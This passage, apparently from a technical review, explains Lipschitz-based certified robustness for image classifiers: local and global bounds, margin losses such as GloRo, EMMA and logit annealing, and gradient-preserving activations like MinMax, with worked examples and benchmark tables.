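Lee and colleagues called their remedy box constraint propagation. The ordinary Lipschitz bound confines each layer's output to a ball around its value for the unperturbed image. Their method also computes the lowest and highest value each unit can take, and these intervals form a box. If a unit has weights w, and the previous layer's output lies in a ball of radius ρ, the unit can move by at most ‖w‖ρ. The previous layer's box gives a second limit, which is the sum of the largest effects each input can have within its interval. The method keeps the values that both limits allow.

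The activations entering the final linear layer must lie in both the ball and the box. The method finds the point in their intersection where the true class's lead over a rival is smallest. Suppose there are two units, the ball has radius 1, and the weight rows for the true class and the rival differ by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The ball alone lets an attacker reduce the lead by 1. If the box fixes the second unit at zero, only the first can move, and the lead shrinks by at most 0.6.

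With more units, a loop finds the worst point. It starts at the worst point of the ball, moves any coordinate outside the box back to the box's edge, and stretches the changes in the other coordinates until the point is on the surface of the ball again. Lee and colleagues proved that the loop takes fewer steps than there are coordinates.

Compared with the ball alone, the boxes reduced the amount added to rival logits by an average of 55% on MNIST, 46% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose from 40.6% to 48.0% on MNIST and from 38.1% to 51.3% on CIFAR-10. It reached 20.1% on Tiny ImageNet, where the 2018 method had learned nothing. Some of the gain in accuracy may be due to the training schedule, which starts with the ordinary loss and gradually shifts to the certified one.

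The method trained at least 12 times faster than the best convex-relaxation method of the time, which reached about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Leino and colleagues found it much slower than their own method, which uses a global bound. On CIFAR-10 it took 47.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 6.9 for theirs, and used 3.5 times as much memory per image.

### Dropping units that cannot change

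The balls in box constraint propagation still grow by each layer's full spectral norm. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, reduced these norms. If a ReLU unit's input stays negative for every allowed perturbation, its output is always zero, so the calculation can delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local bound is never looser than the global one.

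They capped each ReLU at a learned maximum to create more constant units, since a unit whose input stays above the cap is also constant. In their worked example, two layers each multiply three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, with a cap of 1 after each layer, and a final layer sums the results. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. For the input (1, −1, 0) and perturbations up to 0.1, the first layer gives values between 2.7 and 3.3, between −2.2 and −1.8, and between −0.1 and 0.1. The first unit therefore stays at its cap and the second at zero, and the same happens in the next layer. Only the third coordinate can vary, so the local bound is 1.

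On CIFAR-10, training with a local Lipschitz bound raised certified accuracy from 51.3% with box constraint propagation to 54.3%, and clean accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%. These are the best of three runs; the average certified accuracy was 54.0%. The network's global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, so the local bound added 3.3 points at the certification stage. Applying the local bound to a finished network from Lee and colleagues added only half a point, because a network has to learn during training which units to hold constant.

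The local bounds were also fairly close to the global ones. In Huang and colleagues' network, the global bound was 7.89 and the average local bound was 6.68. An adversarially trained network had a global bound of about 23,000 and an average local bound of about 18,500. It kept 70.8% accuracy under attack, yet the local bound certified none of its predictions.

Each image now needs its own power iteration, and training took 69.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 26.0 for box constraint propagation and 6.5 for the global method on the same hardware. The method also has to store the iteration vectors for every training image. When Huang and colleagues started from random vectors instead, with two rounds per step, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy, because training had relied on spectral norm estimates that were far too low. Certification requires less extra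 computation, since only 13.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images need a local bound. The global bound already certifies 51.0%, and an attack defeats another 35.2%.

### A better global bound

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, kept the constant global and improved its calculation. The product bound allows for an activation with any slope between −1 and 1, but ReLU's slope is never negative. They used this fact by splitting the activation into a linear part and a remainder:

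ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

If W is the matrix before the ReLU and G the one after it, the two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖

The first term multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so stretching in one layer can cancel shrinking in the other. For the pair diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), the bound is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, which is between the true value of 1 and the product bound of 4. The new bound never exceeds the product bound, because ‖GW‖ is at most ‖G‖‖W‖. In deeper networks, the method applies the same split at every activation and takes norms of products that span several layers.

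They also bounded the difference between each pair of logits directly, instead of using √2 L for every pair. On their MNIST network, this bound averaged 64 per pair. The product method gave 266 for the same differences, and the √2 L formula with the product bound gave 2,760. Training had not penalised the product bound on this network, so the ratios between these bounds would probably be smaller for a network trained in the older way.

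Fazlyab and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss, only for correctly classified images, that decreases as an image's certified radius grows. Certified accuracy reached 63.4% on MNIST, with 96.3% clean accuracy, and 64.2% on CIFAR-10, with 74.8% clean accuracy. They describe the MNIST result as 7.5 points above the previous best, but their comparison omits the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues had reported with a different activation. On Tiny ImageNet, Fazlyab and colleagues certified 18.0%, below the 23.4% of Huang and colleagues.

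The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the number of layers, although parallel computation can keep the running time roughly proportional to depth. Bounding every pair of logits also requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, and several of the method's settings need tuning by hand.

### Does certification need local bounds?

Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, it does not. Take any finite set of images that a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify at radius ε. Some other function gives these images the same labels and certifies all of them at ε with its global constant. The proof constructs this function, here for two classes:

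1. Two certified images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because their guarded areas cannot share any point.
2. Give every possible input the label of the nearest certified image. The decision boundary then consists of points equally far from two images with different labels. Since those images are more than 2ε apart, every boundary point is more than ε from both, and from all the other certified images, which are at least as far away.
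3. Let the new function's output be the distance to this boundary divided by ε, positive for one class and negative for the other. Moving the input by some distance changes its distance from the boundary by no more than that, so the function's slope is at most 1/ε everywhere.
4. At each certified image the output is larger than 1 in size. A perturbation of length ε can change it by at most 1, so the global constant certifies the image.

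In a one-dimensional example with ε = 1, a cat image at 0 and a dog image at 3, the boundary lies at 1.5. The output has size 1.5 at both images and a slope of 1 everywhere, so both are certified.

This construction counters the claim that global constants are inherently too coarse, but it requires knowing the images and their labels in advance, so it gives no reason to expect good accuracy on new images. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that such networks may be hard to obtain by training, and that the computed bound may be too loose even when the true constant is small enough. ReLU activations also make it hard to combine a tight bound with the slopes that a good classifier needs.

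They therefore measured how close their own networks came to the ideal, in which the computed bound, the true global constant and the local constants would all be equal. They searched for the steepest slopes anywhere and for the steepest slopes near the test images:

| Dataset | Computed global bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
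| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For ordinary networks, the computed bounds were about 54,000 on MNIST and over ten million on the other two datasets. Training removed nearly all of this excess, but the slopes near the images remained well below the global constant. The gap is much wider than the 2% that Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated on their small network by sampling slopes only around the test images. If the steepest slope found on CIFAR-10 were the true global constant, using it instead of the computed bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. Some of the apparent gap may come from the search, which becomes less reliable as images get larger.

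The results on shared network designs show how much the tighter bounds gained in practice. MinMax, in the last two rows, is an activation that sorts each pair of values:

| Method | Activation | MNIST certified (1.58) | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified (36/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method, rerun by Lee and colleagues | ReLU | 40.6% | 63.1% | 38.1% |
| Global bound, Leino and colleagues | ReLU | 51.9% | 67.9% | 51.0% |
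| Boxes, Lee and colleagues | ReLU | 48.0% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| Local bound, Huang and colleagues | Capped ReLU | 55.8% | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| Better global bound, Fazlyab and colleagues | ReLU | 63.4% | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Global bound, Leino and colleagues | MinMax | 62.8% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Local bound, Huang and colleagues | Capped MinMax | not reported | 77.4% | 60.7% |

With a different loss, the plain product bound did about as well as boxes on CIFAR-10 and better on MNIST, using a fraction of the computation. So most of the 13-point gain that boxes seemed to bring on CIFAR-10 was achievable without local information. Local bounds still improved results when the loss was good. When Huang and colleagues combined their local bounds with Leino and colleagues' loss in ReLU networks, certified accuracy rose from 50.1% to 55.8% on MNIST and from 49.3% to 51.3% on CIFAR-10, though the capped activation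 may have contributed.

Among the ReLU networks, the best results came from calculating the global Lipschitz constant more carefully. This fits the 2018 estimate that an ordinary network loses far more in calculating the bound than in using a global constant instead of a local one. However, Fazlyab and colleagues also changed the loss function, and their weak result on Tiny ImageNet suggests that the advantage may not carry over to harder datasets.

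## How should the margin enter the loss?

After 2018, researchers kept the Lipschitz constant small in two ways. Some followed Tsuzuku and colleagues and penalised the computed bound L. Others built 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers guarantee that the output never changes by more than the input does, so L is 1 whatever the weights are. In both cases the certified radius also depends on the margin, which training can increase only through the loss.

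A 1-Lipschitz guarantee does not by itself make a network more robust. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or its robustness.

### An extra class for "cannot certify"

Leino and colleagues gave the network one more output, which means "cannot certify at radius ε" and competes with the real classes. They call the result a GloRo Net, short for globally robust. Suppose the network gives its highest logit to class j. For every other class i, let K_ij be a bound on how fast the lead of j over i can change. The extra logit is then

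largest value, over all i ≠ j, of (logit of i + ε K_ij).

The earlier image has logits 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. With a Lipschitz bound L of 2, √2 L, or 2.83, is a valid K for every pair of classes. At ε = 0.5, adding Kε raises the two lower logits to 2.41 and 1.91, so the extra logit is 2.41. The first logit is still larger, so the network outputs the first class. At ε = 1, the extra logit is 3.83, so the network abstains.

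Whenever a GloRo Net outputs a real class, the prediction is certified. The proof is short:

1. The extra logit is at least as large as every real logit except possibly that of j. If the network outputs a real class, that class must therefore be j, and its logit must exceed the extra one.
2. By the definition of the extra logit, j then leads every rival i by more than ε K_ij.
3. A perturbation no longer than ε can shrink that lead by at most ε K_ij. Every lead stays positive, so j still has the highest logit.

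The paper's simplest version bounds each logit separately and assumes that the top logit falls and the rival rises, both as fast as they can. If we only know that L is 2, the two rates add up to 4. The extra logit at ε = 0.5 would then be 3.0, and the image would just miss its certificate. Bounding the lead directly avoids this assumption.

The extra class also ensures that a network built with radius ε/2 never gives different real labels to two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, because their certified regions would overlap. A "cannot certify" band at least ε wide therefore separates any two classes.

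The enlarged network can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class is never the correct answer, so each label vector gets one more zero. Certified accuracy is the accuracy of the enlarged network.

At ε = 0.5, the example image has a loss of 0.57 in a GloRo Net and 0.64 under the 2018 rule. Both softmax calculations include a rival at 2.41, but the 2018 rule also raises the second rival from 0.5 to 1.91. A GloRo Net keeps the original 1.0 and 0.5 and adds 2.41 as a separate entry. The exponentials of all entries except the true class therefore sum to 18.0 under the 2018 rule and 15.5 in the GloRo Net, compared with 20.1 for the true class.

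With many classes, the difference can be much larger. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3.0 and 199 rivals each have 1.0. The ordinary loss is 3.33, the GloRo loss 3.35 and the 2018 loss 4.72. One extra output adds little to the loss when there are 199 others, so the GloRo loss penalizes a lack of robustness very little until training has lowered most of the rivals' logits.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a second loss, modelled on an adversarial training method called TRADES, which separates being right from being robust:

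ordinary cross-entropy + λ × (change in the probabilities when the extra class joins)

The second term measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence from the ordinary probabilities to the enlarged ones is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of the extra class (in the other direction it is infinite). In the example, q is 0.31 and the divergence is 0.38. Adding the ordinary loss of 0.20 gives 0.57 again, after rounding. So λ = 1 reproduces the first loss, and a larger λ puts more weight on robustness. The second term does not depend on the true label, so it also makes wrong predictions more stable.

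For their best networks they used λ = 1.2 on CIFAR-10, and on Tiny ImageNet, with its 200 classes, they raised λ from 1.2 to 10 during training. They compared the two losses on ReLU networks:

| Dataset and radius | Cross-entropy: clean | Certified | TRADES-style: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 92.9% | 50.1% | 92.8% | 51.9% |
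| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 70.7% | 49.3% | 67.9% | 51.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 31.3% | 13.2% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the second loss raised certified accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. The Tiny ImageNet comparison is less controlled because the run with the second loss lasted twice as many epochs.

### Many rivals at once

The extra logit depends only on the strongest competing class, which can change from one epoch to the next. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that during the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, more than 30% of the images had a different strongest competing class from the epoch before, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Lowering the logit of one competing class may let another's rise, so an epoch can undo progress made in the previous one.

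Their loss, called EMMA (efficient margin maximization), goes back to raising every wrong logit, but by a different amount for each class. For a wrong class i and true class y, it first computes the radius currently certified against that class alone:

κ_i = (logit of y − logit of i) / K_yi

It then clips κ_i to between 0 and ε, adds the clipped value times K_yi to the logit of i, and applies cross-entropy. If the logit of i is already higher than that of the true class, the addition is zero. If the image is certified against i at ε, the addition is ε K_yi. In between, the addition makes the logit of i equal to that of the true class.

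In the example at ε = 0.5, the image is certified against both rivals, so the loss is 0.64, the same as with the 2018 loss. At ε = 1, the two radii are 0.71 and 0.88, both rival logits rise to 3.0, and the loss is log 3, or 1.10. Training treats the clipped radius as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, the logit of rival i would cancel out of the loss whenever the addition makes it equal to the true class's logit.

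Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as adapting to the runner-up class only, but the definition covers every wrong class.

The 2018 method already had a milder form of this idea, the factor α, which reduced the addition for images without a certificate. But α was a single number per image, set by the closest rival. Hu and colleagues report that a loss with a fixed margin did worse than EMMA. The fixed-margin loss needed weaker data augmentation or a smaller training radius to avoid underfitting, and it left a larger gap between clean and certified accuracy. It resembles the 2018 loss but has no α, so the comparison does not test the full 2018 method.

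They also compared EMMA with the TRADES-style loss on an ordinary convolutional network and on their own residual design:

| Dataset | Network | TRADES-style: clean | Certified | EMMA: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 71.7% | 58.8% | 72.5% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 79.6% | 66.2% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 53.4% | 34.0% | 50.6% | 35.0% |
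| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 57.8% | 37.3% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Convolutional | 42.2% | 26.6% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Residual | 45.8% | 28.8% | 43.6% | 30.0% |

(The paper also gives the last figure as 30.3%.) Certified accuracy rose more on the datasets with more classes, as expected from the argument about changing rivals, but clean accuracy fell by two to four points on those datasets. A larger λ in the TRADES-style loss might have produced a similar gain and a similar loss, so we can't tell from the table whether EMMA improves the tradeoff between the two accuracies or only shifts the balance toward certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 both accuracies rose, though by less than a point.

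Networks trained with EMMA still lose more accuracy than ordinary networks as the number of classes grows. Hu and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes, at a radius of 1. Between 100 classes and the full 1,000, an ordinary network's accuracy dropped by about 10%, while both the clean and the certified accuracy of EMMA networks dropped by about 30%. Hu and colleagues suggest that more classes mean more boundaries to keep away from the images.

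### Hinge losses, offsets and temperatures

In a 1-Lipschitz network the loss can be simpler. The network cannot widen its margins by scaling up its logits, because the layers don't allow it, so a fixed demand is enough. The hinge loss states the demand most directly:

loss = max(0, √2 L ε − margin)

For the example image, this is 0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.83 at ε = 1. An image that has the required margin contributes nothing, so training works only on the others.

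*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) used a smoother loss with two settings, an offset u and a temperature t. It subtracts u from the true class's logit, divides all the logits by t, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With u = √2 L ε and t = 1, this is the 2018 loss.

The offset sets the required margin, and the temperature determines how sharply the loss distinguishes images that have this margin from images that don't. In the example with u = 1.41, the true class still leads by 0.59 after the subtraction. The gradient pushes its logit upwards with a strength of 0.10 at t = 1/4, 0.47 at t = 1 and 0.62 at t = 4. As t approaches zero, the loss turns into the hinge loss. As t grows, all images get nearly the same push, however large their margins are.

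Prach and Lampert chose u = √2 and t = 1/4, which asks a 1-Lipschitz network for a certified radius of 1 on the training images. They then varied u and t together for their smallest network on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius (u/√2) | t | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
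| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The networks in the second and third rows have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255, the usual test radius. But the third network's clean accuracy is 7 points lower, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 15 points higher. A comparison at one radius can therefore hide a large difference in what the networks were trained to do.

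The best training radius was always larger than the test radius, and it was four times as large for a test radius of 1. Hu and colleagues also train beyond the test radius, starting at a tenth of it and reaching twice its value halfway through training. One likely reason a larger training radius helps is that margins are smaller on new images than on the training images. The training radius can still be too large, as every figure in the last row is lower than in the row above.

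Doubling both u and t has the same effect as halving all the logits, apart from a constant factor on the loss. The table therefore also shows what happens when u and t stay fixed and the network's Lipschitz constant falls from 16 in the first row to 1/16 in the last.

### Are 1-Lipschitz networks less accurate?

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not limit what a classifier can learn, though many researchers have assumed it does. They attribute the poor results of Lipschitz-constrained networks partly to the usual temperature.

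Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction, so the constraint rules out no decision boundary. To check that training can find complicated boundaries, the team trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of the labels. Another 1-Lipschitz network learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with ever smaller spikes.

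The problem is with ordinary cross-entropy, which has t = 1. A 1-Lipschitz version of the example network would give the logits 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and its loss would be 0.50 instead of 0.20. An ordinary network could reduce this loss by scaling up its logits, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't. Correctly classified images therefore keep a sizeable loss, and training keeps widening their margins when it could be correcting the remaining errors.

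Béthune and colleagues illustrated this with two classes, each with 90% of its points in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. With a large t, the network treated the small clusters as noise, but with a small t it fitted them. (Their temperature multiplies the logits, so it is the inverse of t.)

When t is very large, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average certified radius, with the radii of misclassified images counted as negative. This is a poor goal. The team proved that for some pairs of classes that don't overlap, the classifier with the highest average radius is barely better than guessing.

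With the temperature or the hinge margin tuned for accuracy, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 validation images, using 0.4 million parameters and no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. The ordinary network in Leino and colleagues' comparison reached 85.7%. The two networks differ in design, so the comparison is not direct, but the result casts doubt on the claim that 1-Lipschitz networks are inherently inaccurate.

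Networks reach that accuracy when their certified radii are small. Béthune and colleagues varied the settings of three losses: cross-entropy, the hinge loss, and a mixture of the hinge loss with an unlimited reward for margin. For a given network design, all three showed a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. So training for large certified radii lowers accuracy, at least with the methods tried so far, but the constraint itself does not.

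The temperature t also affects how well a network does on new images. In experiments using between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, networks with a smaller t needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. With a larger t, the gap was small, but accuracy levelled off early.

### Rewarding margin without limit, and holding back

The hinge loss stops asking for margin once an image has enough. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, took the opposite approach, called certificate regularisation, and rewarded every correctly classified image in proportion to its margin:

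loss = ordinary cross-entropy − γ max(0, margin)

With γ = 0.5, the example image has a loss of 0.20 − 1.0, or −0.80. This loss only makes sense if the layers fix L, since otherwise the network could lower it indefinitely by scaling up its logits.

The formula comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), who object to its gradient. Cross-entropy pushes the true logit less as its lead grows; in the example the push is 0.18. The reward adds a constant push of 0.5 however large the margin is, so it dominates the gradient on easy images. This push drops abruptly to zero when the margin reaches zero, so the reward does not help with misclassified images.

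They also give a theoretical argument that a Lipschitz network can't have a large margin on every training image. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels and is small when L is small. The training loss for margins is at least the error rate on new images, minus twice the complexity, minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. However, this bound is weak unless the error rate on new images is high, and the theorem doesn't show that it has to be. The theorem is also consistent with the random-label experiment, where the network had to get the labels right but did not need large margins.

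Lai and colleagues therefore designed a loss that turns its attention away from images with large margins. Logit annealing starts from the loss of Prach and Lampert, with an offset and a temperature T. If p is the probability of the true class after both adjustments, the new loss is

−T (1 − p)^β log p

The factor (1 − p)^β, adapted from focal loss, shrinks quickly as p approaches 1. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.2 keeps 64% of its loss, while one with p = 0.95 keeps only 0.25%.

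The example image shows how the losses compare. At a radius of 0.5 it has a certificate, and at a radius of 1 it doesn't:

| Loss | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 rule, full addition | 0.64 | 1.54 |
| 2018 rule, highest rival only (Ono and colleagues) | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| GloRo, cross-entropy | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| EMMA | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.83 |
| Offset with t = 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
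| Logit annealing, T = 1 and β = 2 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

The ratio between the columns matters more than the absolute sizes, which the learning rate can compensate for. The first four losses still spend considerable training effort on images that are already certified, while the last three spend most of it on images that are not.

On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied most with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100, compared with 0.080 for logit annealing), which fits their criticism that this method directs training effort at images that are already easy.

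They also trained their own networks with and without logit annealing:

| Dataset | Logit annealing | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 81.0% | 70.2% | 57.1% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 53.6% | 40.2% | 28.6% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet | No | 48.8% | 36.4% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
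| ImageNet | Yes | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

On ImageNet, clean accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii rose together, so the new loss did more than trade one for the other. The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear, since a smaller network gained 0.8 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but lost 2 points at 108/255.

In these ablations, changing the loss function raised certified accuracy by between zero and about two and a half points. The choice of offset and temperature mattered far more. In Prach and Lampert's table, certified accuracy at 108/255 ranged from 3.3% to 47.9% on the same network, depending on those two settings. A comparison between two losses is therefore convincing only if the researchers tuned the margin equally well for both.

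## Why does ReLU weaken the certificate, and what replaces it?

A training loss can widen margins only as far as the network's slope allows. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the certificate uses L = 1, even if the network's actual slope is smaller. A network whose outputs change only half as fast as this bound permits has margins, and therefore certified radii, about half as large as they could be, and ReLU causes much of this shortfall.

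ReLU weakens the certificate by shortening the gradient, which training computes one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. ReLU sets the gradient's entry to zero for every unit whose input was negative, and a linear layer with a spectral norm of at most 1 can't restore the lost length. For example, a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but if the second unit is off, it becomes (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6. This is called gradient norm attenuation. If each of ten layers kept 90% of the length, the network would end up with 35% of the slope its bound allows.

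ReLU preserves the whole gradient only when every unit that affects the output is positive, but then ReLU does nothing and the network is linear. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a more general result for networks with one output and weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1. Such a network is linear if its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere and its activation acts on each value separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid do.

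### The absolute value as a test

The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, where it bends. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces its norm to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

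Suppose a classifier must tell whether |x| is above or below 1, using the sign of a single score. The input x = 3 is 2 away from the boundary. A 1-Lipschitz network that computes |x| − 1 gives it a score of 2 and certifies the full distance. The ReLU network with norm-1 layers computes half that score, so it certifies a radius of only 1.

Other ReLU networks may come closer to |x|, depending on the norm. Huster, Chiang and Chadha showed in 2018 that no ReLU network can approximate |x| arbitrarily well between −1 and 1 if the product of its layers' l∞ norms is at most 1, as González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) recount in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*. (The l∞ norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.)

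Anil and colleagues also saw this effect when they trained MNIST networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 and measured the steepest slope at each training image. The ReLU network reached only about 8, while a network with their own activation came much closer to 10. They also found that tighter Lipschitz limits made ReLU units stay positive more often. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were positive on every training image, so they acted as linear units on that data.

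### Sorting instead of cutting

GroupSort replaces ReLU. It divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MinMax, which Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed in 2016 under another name. ReLU turns the pair (−3, 4), which has length 5, into (0, 4), which has length 4. MinMax, with the larger value first, turns the same pair into (4, −3), which still has length 5. The gradient also keeps its length, because MinMax either swaps its entries or leaves them in place.

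MinMax is still nonlinear, since it maps both (−3, 4) and (4, −3) to (4, −3). It folds the plane along the line where the two values are equal. Points on the same side of the fold stay the same distance apart, and points on opposite sides may move closer together, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

With MinMax, a network can compute |x| without loosening the Lipschitz bound. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns |x|. Both linear layers have spectral norm 1.

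Researchers have since proposed other activations that preserve the gradient's length:

- The Householder activation of Singla and colleagues also folds the plane of each pair, but along a line through the origin whose angle the network learns. MinMax is the special case in which the line is at 45 degrees.
- The N-activation of Prach and Lampert acts on single values. Its graph looks like a letter N: it rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 and rises again, with learned turning points. The theorem about activations that never decrease doesn't apply to it because of the falling part.
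- β-Abs, from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, takes the absolute value of a fixed share β of the values and leaves the rest alone.

With β = 0.5, β-Abs can do everything that MinMax does. For a pair (a, b), rotate by 45 degrees to get (a − b, a + b)/√2, take the absolute value of the first entry, and rotate back. The result is

((a + b + |a − b|)/2, (a + b − |a − b|)/2),

which is the larger value followed by the smaller. For (−3, 4), these are (1 + 7)/2 = 4 and (1 − 7)/2 = −3. The rotations preserve length, so the neighbouring linear layers can absorb them without raising any norm.

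### How much the choice matters

Anil and colleagues tested how well different activations use the slope they are allowed. They chose pairs of probability distributions and trained 1-Lipschitz networks to make the difference between their average outputs on the two as large as possible. The best possible function was a cone with slope 1, which scores exactly 1:

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
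|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting the whole layer did best here, but Anil et al. found that it was often harder to train than MinMax. It also adds no expressive power over MinMax, since several consecutive MinMax layers can sort any list by swapping neighbours.

Fitting a cone requires the maximum slope everywhere, but classification does not, so this test exaggerates ReLU's disadvantage. Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets give more direct evidence about certification. In the earlier comparison of bounds, replacing ReLU with MinMax raised their certified accuracy by about 11 percentage points on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, and also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

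Once an activation preserves the gradient's length, the exact choice matters much less. Hu and colleagues compared four versions of their 2026 network, certified at 36/255:

| Activation | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 84.4% | 72.7% | 56.9% | 43.5% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
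| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 43.2% |

Certified accuracy varies by less than one point on both datasets. The first two activations are equally expressive, so the difference of 0.2 to 0.3 points between them must come from training. The comparison doesn't include a ReLU network, so it doesn't show how much certified accuracy a modern design would lose by using ReLU.

How much ReLU weakens the certificate also depends on how the bound is calculated. Fazlyab and colleagues used a tighter global bound and certified more CIFAR-10 images with ReLU than the GloRo Nets did with MinMax. Their loss also differed, but the result suggests that much of the weakness comes from combining ReLU with a layer-by-layer bound.

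### Which functions can these networks approximate?

Anil and colleagues proved that MinMax networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily well on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem covers inputs measured in the l2 norm, but it constrains the weights differently from most certified networks. Each row of the first matrix must have an l2 norm of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix must sum to at most 1.

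Anil and his co-authors showed that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if it has two properties. First, it is closed under taking maxima and minima. Second, it can match any two values at any two inputs, provided the values differ by no more than the distance between the inputs. The family of MinMax networks has both properties. The first holds because placing two networks side by side and sorting their outputs gives the larger and the smaller output at every input.

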